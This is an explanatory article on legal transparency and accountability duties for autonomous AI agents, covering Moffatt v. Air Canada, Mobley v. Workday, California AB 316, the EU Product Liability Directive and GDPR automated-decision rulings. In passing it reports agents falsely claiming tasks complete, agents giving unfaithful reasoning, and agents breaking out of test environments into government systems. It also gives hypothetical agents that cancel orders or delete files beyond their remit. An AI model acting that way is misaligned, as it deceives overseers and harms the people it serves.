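# Transparency and accountability requirements for autonomous AI systems in organisations

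## What transparency and accountability ask of a system that acts on its own

An autonomous AI system is a deployed AI system that decides or acts without a person approving each step. Companies and public bodies now use such systems to answer customers, pay invoices, write software and sift job applications. Transparency requirements oblige organisations to keep and hand over information about how their systems work and what those systems did. Accountability requirements determine who must answer for the results, and to whom. Some requirements are statutes backed by fines, and others are technical standards or official advice. Lawmakers drafted many of the older ones with human decision-makers in mind.

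The main kind of autonomous system today is the AI agent, which plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with limited human involvement, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems.

### How an agent works

A typical agent is built around a large language model, the kind that also powers chatbots. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists the other parts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier in the task or from previous tasks. Tools connect the model to other software, and one agent can serve as a tool for another. The model plans a series of steps, calls a tool, takes in the result, and then carries on, retries or changes the plan. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats tool use as the critical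 difference between an agent and a language model on its own. A chatbot only shows a bad paragraph to its user, but an agent with the same model may already have emailed it to a customer.

IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it can choose among those actions, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person has to approve a step. A programming agent that can read any file in any order, but can't change one, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that can edit files and browse the web, but needs approval for each action, has little autonomy and a large action-space. IMDA treats wide access and irreversible actions as making a failure worse, and autonomy as making one more likely.

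The distinction between what an agent can do and how closely people supervise it matters for accountability because different people often decide each. For example, someone in the IT department may give the agent an email account, while someone else decides that nobody needs to check its emails before they are sent. After a failure, someone must be accountable for each decision.

### A rejected application

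Suppose a company advertises a job and uses a recruiting agent, bought from a supplier, for the first screening of applications. The agent reads an application, gets a rating from a second supplier's scoring agent, and emails the applicant a rejection. Nobody at the company has read the application. The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Each supplier is a provider, because it develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name.

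Nannini and colleagues list CV screening, ranking and drafting rejection emails among the ordinary actions of recruitment agents. IMDA describes agents from X0PA, a recruitment software company, that have human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. But the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded in its March 2026 report *Recruitment rewired* that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It also found that employers must do better at informing candidates.

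After the rejection, three parties might want to know quite different things.

| Who is asking | Questions |
|---|---|
| The applicant | Did software reject me? Which facts about me counted, and were they right? Can a person look at it again? |
| The employer | What did our agent send to the scoring agent, and what came back? Did it follow our instructions? How many other applicants did this happen to? |
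| A regulator | Which versions and instructions were running that day? Could anyone at the company have stepped in? Do rejection rates differ between groups of applicants? Which company had which legal duty? |

No single party has all the information. The employer has its own instructions and a copy of the email, the second supplier has whatever produced the rating, and the applicant has only the email.

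### Transparency for whom

One disclosure can't serve all of these people. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes a draft technical standard based on this premise. It defines transparency as the transfer of information to a particular stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the stakeholder can understand. Source code would fail the last requirement for a job applicant. The draft grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for each of five groups, so the same system can score well for accident investigators and badly for users. The other three groups are the wider public, safety certifiers, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

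Four audiences matter most for systems inside organisations. The deployer needs to know what the system can and can't do, and to see what it is doing, in order to supervise it. The affected person needs to know that a system played a part in a decision and why that decision was made. A regulator or court needs evidence detailed enough to test the organisation's own account. The public needs less detailed information, such as which organisations use these systems, for what purposes and with what results.

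The affected person does not fit neatly into the P7001 groups. The rejected applicant never used the recruiting agent, yet has far more at stake than a bystander. Nannini and colleagues argue that the duty to inform people under EU law extends beyond the person who set the task, because someone who receives an email from an agent may not know that an AI system is involved. They call identifying and notifying everyone affected by a widely connected agent a "non-trivial" challenge, which probably understates the difficulty when the agent can write to anybody.

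### Accountability as a relationship

An organisation can tell people a great deal and still not be accountable. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and then judge it, and a bad verdict can have consequences for the actor. Bovens was writing about European institutions, but AI researchers have adopted his definition, and *No One to Blame* (2026) applies it to AI agents.

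A forum is whoever can call the actor to account, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional body. First the actor supplies information and, after a failure, usually reasons as well. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and finally passes judgement. Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens thinks sanctions must at least be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The consequence may be a fine or only bad publicity, and it need not come from the forum itself, since many ombudsmen can expose and recommend but not enforce.

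By this test, a company that publishes a web page about its recruiting agent is transparent, but the page alone does not make it accountable, because no particular forum examines it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that use language models, adds the standards by which the forum judges, which Bovens's short definition leaves out. The employer in the example might face a data protection authority, an employment tribunal and its own auditors over the same rejection, each with its own standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes.

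Could the agent itself be the accountable actor? Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that too much of today's AI is unaccountable because people can't question it, discuss its answers with it or sanction it. A language model can reply to a question, but its reply commits nobody, and a fine has no effect on software. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists treating AI systems as moral agents among the barriers to accountability. Singapore's IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Britain's ICO likewise rejects the idea that an agent's independence removes human and organisational responsibility (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026).

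Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, is narrower than accountability. Bovens lists civil remedies as one of the consequences an actor may face, but liability and accountability can each occur without the other. The employer could settle the applicant's claim without explaining anything. A regulator with the power to do so could fine the employer for missing records, even if no applicant can show a loss.

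### Records, explanations and someone to answer

The duties that apply to autonomous systems are of three kinds. Record duties require organisations to keep logs, in which a system automatically records events as it runs. Sufficiently complete logs form an audit trail, from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what took each action, when, and on whose authority. Explanation duties require organisations to tell an affected person how the system contributed to a decision. The third kind assigns responsibility to a particular person or organisation.

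Transparency and accountability both depend on records. Accountability looks backwards, but the evidence has to exist already, so *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) concludes that whoever may have to give an account may also need to decide in advance what information to preserve. An employer without logs can still send an applicant a letter of reasons, but it cannot know whether those reasons are true. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for logs because its stated reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out the factors that produced the decision. Nannini and colleagues also cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete while the state of the underlying system contradicted those reports.

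Records alone are also of little use to the applicant. Few applicants could understand a log of several hundred tool calls, so someone has to turn it into reasons before the applicant can notice that, say, the agent misread a date. A rule or contract also has to specify who keeps the second supplier's log and who must produce it, or there may be no log when the regulator asks for it. And unless the log ties each action to an identifiable agent and to the person who authorised it, it can't be used to establish who is accountable.

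It is unfair to assign someone responsibility without the other two. Nannini and colleagues discuss a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the human overseer of an AI system may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

These duties differ in legal force. Binding law, such as the EU's AI Act or its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies whether or not an organisation has agreed to it. The AI Act has no separate legal category for agents, but it covers them because they meet its definition of an AI system. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, though following one can bring a legal advantage. Under the AI Act, a provider that applies a harmonised European standard gets a presumption of conformity once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. Guidance, such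 as IMDA's framework, is weaker still. The legal blog Inside Privacy points out that the ICO does not present its January 2026 report on agents even as guidance.

### Where agents strain the rules

Rules for automated decisions tend to be written for a single system that takes in a file and gives out an answer. The recruiting agent instead works in several steps. It extracts facts from the CV, chooses which of them to pass on, words the request to the scoring agent, interprets the rating and writes the email. If it drops a job from the applicant's history in the first step, the result will be wrong even if every later step works perfectly. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents a stock figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little. It is also unclear which step was "the decision" that the employer has to explain. Arguably it was the rating, or the instruction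 that turned a low rating into a rejection.

IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, especially before irreversible actions such as sending communications. With such a checkpoint, a person would have seen the rejection email before it was sent, though not necessarily the dropped job. Human approval of every step would also help, but IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and people who approve a long stream of requests grow tired or start to trust the machine too much.

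The number of companies involved is a separate difficulty. With committees and government departments in mind, Bovens uses "the problem of many hands" to describe how hard it is for outsiders to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. IMDA's simplified supply chain for agents runs from model developers through platform, tool and system providers to deployers and end users, and several of these may be separate companies. When an agent runs on another company's general-purpose model, the AI Act treats the model and the agent separately and gives each provider its own duties. The ICO lists a similar problem in data protection law, where it can be hard to tell which company is the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and which is a processor acting on the controller's behalf.

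Courts and regulators often avoid the problem of many hands by holding the organisation as a whole to account, without establishing which official did what. Bovens calls this corporate accountability. It suits a case with one employer but helps less when a supplier the applicant has never heard of holds the missing evidence.

Finally, an agent given the same task twice may act differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, running each task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service with refunds and bookings. The researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where a model allowed it. They measured consistency of outcome by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the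 share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and averaging over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five.

Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues say complicates compliance auditing. The benchmarks didn't cover hiring, and the team used a single agent set-up for each one, so the scores don't transfer directly to a recruiting agent. Besides chance, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines ambiguous instructions, which a deployer can work on, and changes of plan between runs as possible causes of inconsistency.

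The same CV could pass an agent's screening on Tuesday and fail on Wednesday. An investigator therefore can't check a past decision by running the agent again, as they could with a fixed credit-scoring formula, which should give the same answer for the same figures a year later. A new run shows what the agent does now, and only the log of the original run can show how it treated the applicant.

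## Moffatt v. Air Canada and the rule that the organisation answers for its system

Moffatt v. Air Canada is one of the best-known rulings on who is responsible for an automated system. Air Canada offered no evidence about how its system worked, and it lost a claim worth a few hundred dollars.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces part of the answer from a screenshot. The chatbot told Moffatt that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate by filling in a form within 90 days of the ticket's date. But the answer linked to the airline's bereavement page,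 which ruled out reductions after the trip.

Moffatt bought an outbound ticket for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, five days later, a ticket back for $845.38. An airline employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking and later sent the airline the screenshot. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. The airline still refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

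### What the tribunal decided

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements in Canadian law. Moffatt had to show that each element was more likely than not to be met.

| What Moffatt had to show | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
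| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| Air Canada made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Customers had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

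Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The phrase "separate legal entity" is often attributed to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of what the argument amounted to. He called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would have been weak even if a person had answered Moffatt, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

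The finding of negligence rests on less evidence. Rivers did not examine how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, because the airline had told him nothing about it. He relied on the wrong answer and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should check one of its pages against another. The legal standard was reasonable care, not perfect accuracy, so a company with good test records and a prompt correction might have had a real defence, particularly if its system usually answered correctly and went wrong once.

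Missing evidence hurt Air Canada twice more. It relied on the terms of its tariff without supplying them, so Rivers rejected the contractual defence. It also denied Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare without giving one of its own. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning that he assumed the airline had kept the evidence back because it would not have helped. He accepted $380 as the fare and awarded $650.88 in damages, which interest and fees brought to $812.02. (His own figures actually give damages of $670.88. Two ten-dollar slips in the arithmetic both went against Moffatt.)

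The decision has very little authority. The tribunal's job is to resolve disputes quickly and informally, and it can accept evidence that a court would not. Rivers decided the case on paper, without a hearing, and an employee represented the airline. Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court, but no court has to follow the reasoning in another case. Business Law Today concludes that companies remain liable for their AI tools, but concedes that this was not a court decision. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and "rather superficially analyzed", though he expected many similar cases to follow. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it both a milestone and an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

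The case also concerned only information that a chatbot gave Moffatt, who then bought the tickets. An AI agent with access to the booking system could have sold the tickets and paid the refund itself, and a tribunal might then have had to decide whether the airline was bound by a transaction it had never meant to allow.

### California takes the defence away

California's legislature has rejected the argument that the software is to blame, rather than wait for a higher court to do so. AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026 according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Under the section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any machine-based system that varies in its autonomy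 and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment. This includes both a simple chatbot and an agent with a company credit card.

The bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was concerned with more than refunds. Her *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, and calls the bill a "simple but powerful guardrail".

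The California provision is simple, but its power is debatable because it gives nobody a new right to sue. A plaintiff still has to prove an ordinary claim, usually under the general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as summarised in the legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. Under the final wording in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still present any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was at fault.

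A company that can't plead that its AI agent acted on its own might use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Suppose a purchasing agent, told to find cheaper packaging, cancels a customer's order to free up stock. The company could try to show that its instructions were sensible, the agent had passed its tests, and the cancellation was unforeseeable. A court would have to distinguish this permitted defence from the barred one. The answer probably depends on whether the court asks if the company could foresee this particular act, or only that an agent with these permissions might do some damage.

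The other exception allows defendants to blame each other. The company that uses an agent can blame the company that built it, which can blame the developer of the underlying model. Section 1714.46 contains no rule for dividing fault among them.

### Suing the supplier as the employer's agent

Air Canada ran its own website, so there was no question in Moffatt about whose system it was. But job applicants often face an employer that uses another company's software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used the screening platform of Workday, a large supplier of personnel software. By his account, many rejections came within minutes, often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that in February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

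Title VII, the main US federal law against discrimination at work, applies to employers and defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. The federal laws on age and disability have parallel wording. Mobley argued that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday, which made the company their agent. (The word has its legal meaning here. The alleged agent is Workday the company, and its software need not be an AI agent at all.)

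In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to go ahead on this theory. A disparate-impact claim requires proof that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, but not proof of intent. Lin reasoned that, on the facts Mobley alleged, the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". She found nothing in the federal anti-discrimination statutes that distinguishes delegating to an automated agent from delegating to a live human.

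The law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* stresses that the court found the agency theory plausible at the motion-to-dismiss stage. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. Mobley still has to prove that Workday acted as an agent and that its tools discriminated.

Control may be the hardest part of the agency theory to establish. Under American common law, an agent acts on behalf of another party, the principal, and is subject to its control. An employer that can't inspect Workday's proprietary rules or watch them operate seems to have little control, so a supplier could argue that it is an independent contractor and outside the statute. Chang, who favours liability for suppliers, replies that a right of control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. Workday's customers can switch features off or reconfigure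 them, audit the results, overrule individual decisions and end the contract. This reply is reasonable for a product with such settings, but less convincing where the customer's only real choice is whether to use the supplier's system at all.

The agency theory also needs a limit, or every software company in the hiring process would become an employer. Chang bases the limit on how much a product influences the decision. The theory covers a supplier that scores or rejects candidates, but not one that only stores applications in a database. In the example of the recruiting agent, the maker of the scoring agent would face liability, while the company that hosts the employer's email would not. Treating the supplier as an agent gives the applicant another defendant but does not reduce the employer's own duties under Title VII.

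In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age claims as a nationwide collective action, which lets other applicants over forty join the case. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026 the company argued that federal age law gives job applicants, unlike employees, no disparate-impact claim. Two federal appeals courts have agreed with that view, HR Dive notes. Workday added that a contrary 2017 ruling by the California court rested on deference to a government agency's reading of the law, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The district court answered that the earlier ruling did not depend on deference, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately.

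On 22 June 2026 Lin refused most of Workday's request to throw out the latest amendments, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply even when both the applicant and the job are outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its Californian headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in a work history. A claim on behalf of Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs did not follow the right procedure to add it.

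Workday says that the claims are false, and that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". The denial matters because the agency theory depends on how much the employers delegated. Records could help settle this by showing how often employers interviewed people whom the software had marked down. If they did so regularly, Workday looks more like a supplier of advice. If they almost never did, the software's recommendation was in practice the decision.

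### The EU makes missing evidence expensive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends the law on defective products to software. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care, so the question of reasonable care, which Rivers dealt with so briefly, does not arise. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985.

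The revised directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after release if the defect came from software updates under the manufacturer's control.

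Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them with evidence. Suppose a company launches a storage app in 2027 with an agent that deletes duplicate files, and a customer permanently loses their family photographs.

1. The customer gives the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as an old screenshot of the folder and the agent's message that it had finished tidying. She doesn't have to know why the photographs went.
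2. At her request, the court orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must keep the order necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. The obvious thing to ask for is the log of that run, along with the agent's instructions and version number.
3. If the log shows that the customer approved the deletion, it may win the case for the company. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the app was defective.
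4. The customer must still connect the defect to her loss. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes the connection if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. Lost files fit a faulty file-deleting agent very well.
5. The company may rebut either presumption. For that it needs evidence of what the agent did, and it has just failed to produce any.

Rivers was free to draw his adverse inference or not. Under the directive, the presumption follows automatically from the failure to disclose.

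A company that never kept a log might argue that it has no evidence at its disposal to disclose. This may defeat the presumption in step 3, but it is risky. A court must also presume a defect when the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging, and the AI Act requires logging in high-risk systems. For other products, such as the storage app, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company would then have to rebut a presumption about a system whose behaviour it can't reconstruct, and running the agent again would prove little if it acts differently each time.

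Neither Moffatt nor Mobley could have used this law, because it doesn't cover an overpriced ticket or a lost job opportunity. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The law also doesn't make most deployers liable, such as an employer that merely uses a recruiting agent, because liability falls mainly on manufacturers, importers and anyone who substantially modifies a product.

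In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the remaining cases. It would have helped people who sue over somebody's fault, including a deployer's, and could have covered losses such as those from discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. National law therefore still governs these claims, and the help a claimant gets with missing logs varies by country.

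### Does existing law suffice?

The argument that existing law suffices is fairly strong, even though the technology is new. Rivers used a test for misrepresentation from a 1993 judgment of Canada's Supreme Court. Lin applied statutes that long predate AI screening, the oldest from 1964. Neither needed a theory of machine responsibility or excused a company because software had done the work. AB 316 mostly confirms what a sensible judge would have decided without it.

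Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December, argues instead that essential liability gaps remain for AI agents, especially regarding the developers of AI models.

Developers of general-purpose models are hard to reach with the laws described above. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling to a consumer, whereas the developer of a model inside another company's chatbot may never have dealt with the customer. AB 316 covers developers, but it only removes a defence. The agency theory doesn't fit them well either. The model inside a recruiting agent may carry great weight in the decision, which is Chang's test, but the employer never asked the model's developer to do its hiring and the developer never took on the job. The Product Liability Directive fits better because it makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the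 manufacturer of the whole product, and a model can be a component. The claimant must still show, or get the court to presume, that the model was defective, and it may not have been if the harm came from a vague instruction and a careless grant of permissions.

Contracts can shift the cost further. In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the deployers of their systems, who often have less power and money and are badly placed to spot risks. Such a contract doesn't normally stop the victim from suing the deployer, but it leaves the cost with a company that can't retrain the model.

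There is still a case for leaving much of the liability with deployers, because they choose the task, grant the agent its permissions and decide how often a person checks its work. A model's developer may not know that a customer has connected the model to a refund system, or that nobody is monitoring it. Making developers pay for every downstream failure would give deployers less reason to be careful. The case for developer liability is strongest when the fault is in the model and the deployer could not have found it through reasonable testing.

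The small number of court cases is poor evidence that the law works. According to Claims Journal, surveys show that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, yet there has been little litigation over them. Experts suggest that many applicants don't know software assessed them, and that suing over new technology is complicated. Better liability rules would not help people who never learn they have a claim.

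On this evidence, existing law works well when the deployer dealt directly with the person harmed and the mistake is visible, as it was in Moffatt's screenshot. It works much less well when a supplier holds the evidence or the cause lies in the model. Some legislators take a similar view. In November 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It suggested that the UK may need, among other measures, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

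Australia's Parliament took up the question in the same year through a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Its remit included the adequacy of existing laws, as the law firm Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook* explains. The committee's final report contains more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, and supports a dedicated AI Safety Regulator and a standing parliamentary committee to monitor AI. None is law yet, and the federal government has still to decide which to adopt.

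## Automated decisions under the GDPR: what an organisation must explain

Many rejected applicants never sue because nobody tells them that software assessed them. The EU's GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to know about some automated decisions and to have them explained. It applies to personal data whatever technology is used, so an AI agent that screens CVs is subject to the same articles as a credit-scoring formula.

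Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person concerned, as with a CV, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data from somewhere else, such as a former employer. Under both, the organisation must disclose, without being asked, that it takes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the processing may mean for the person. Article 15 entitles people to ask for the same information later, along with a copy of their data. These duties fall on the controller, which for a job application is normally the employer.

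Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

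A decision can be "solely" automated even if an employee clicked a button. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), by the legal scholar Metikoš (2023), cites guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities on this point. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a covered decision, and Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that recruitment agents trigger. An employer whose agent rejects applications that no person has read therefore needs one of the exceptions, most likely the contract exception. The same guidelines accept that automated sifting may be necessary for a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications, but an employer with forty applications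 would struggle to argue that. Consent is a weak basis, because an applicant who fears losing the job by refusing hasn't consented freely.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other customers. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

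The data protection commissioner for the German state of Hesse rejected a woman's complaint, and she went to court. The court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

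The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Because the score played such a determining role, the judges held that it was itself a decision, even though another company sent the refusal.

The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling closes that gap. More drastically, it also means that producing such a score is unlawful unless an exception covers it, because the court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone objects.

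The scoring agent in the recruitment example is in much the same position. If the employer's recruiting agent rejects everybody below a certain rating, the rating is very probably a decision, even if its supplier calls it advice. It is less clear whether the rating counts as a decision when recruiters overrule, say, one low rating in five, because the court gave no threshold for how strongly the recipient must rely on a score.

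SCHUFA was also a controller. A supplier that rates applications purely on the employer's instructions may be only a processor, in which case the duty to explain stays with the employer. The employer then needs a contract that entitles it to the supplier's information. Otherwise, like OQ's bank, it will be unable to give an explanation.

### The procedure "actually applied"

A dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month led to the leading ruling on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency argued in court that this was protected by trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data about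 her "equal weighting".

The court's decision was final, but the Vienna city council, which had to enforce it, considered that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had provided no further information. CK then went to court herself. The score that the agency had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract.

The Viennese court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could verify this information, the agency would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

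In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The organisation must provide an explanation even if the system is complex.

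The judges derived the test from the right to contest a decision, which is of little use to someone who can't understand the reasons for it. The person must at least be able to tell which of their data the system used. The CJEU suggested that for a credit profile it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. From such a counterfactual explanation, CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

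The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the calculation used, so a clear and plausible letter about some other calculation would not be enough. The agency therefore had to explain how it had reached the real assessment and why that differed from the score it had shown CK.

CK has limited means of checking whether she has received a faithful explanation. The Viennese court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify it. The CJEU pointed her to the general right of access, which lets her check that the agency's data about her are correct. That would expose a wrong date of birth, but not necessarily a false account of how much the date of birth had mattered. She would probably need a regulator or a court to uncover a false account.

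A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must submit it to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access where it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that no country can fix the result in advance. The compromise is sensible but slow. When the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years had passed since the agency lost its case in Austria.

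### Two reviewers in Kraków

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers whom it accused of fraud, and argued that people had made these decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then had to examine other facts and circumstances. The two had to agree, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and found meaningful human intervention.

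On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the drivers. Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The reviewers worked remotely in Kraków, and Uber had not made their qualifications or knowledge clear. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or asked for their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible enough.

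The two courts judged the same procedure, but the district court relied on Uber's description of it and the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had actually done. An employer whose recruiters review an AI agent's rejections before they are sent should therefore keep records of what the recruiter saw, how long the review took and how often recruiters overruled the agent. The employer would struggle to show meaningful intervention if a recruiter had approved 400 rejections in an hour.

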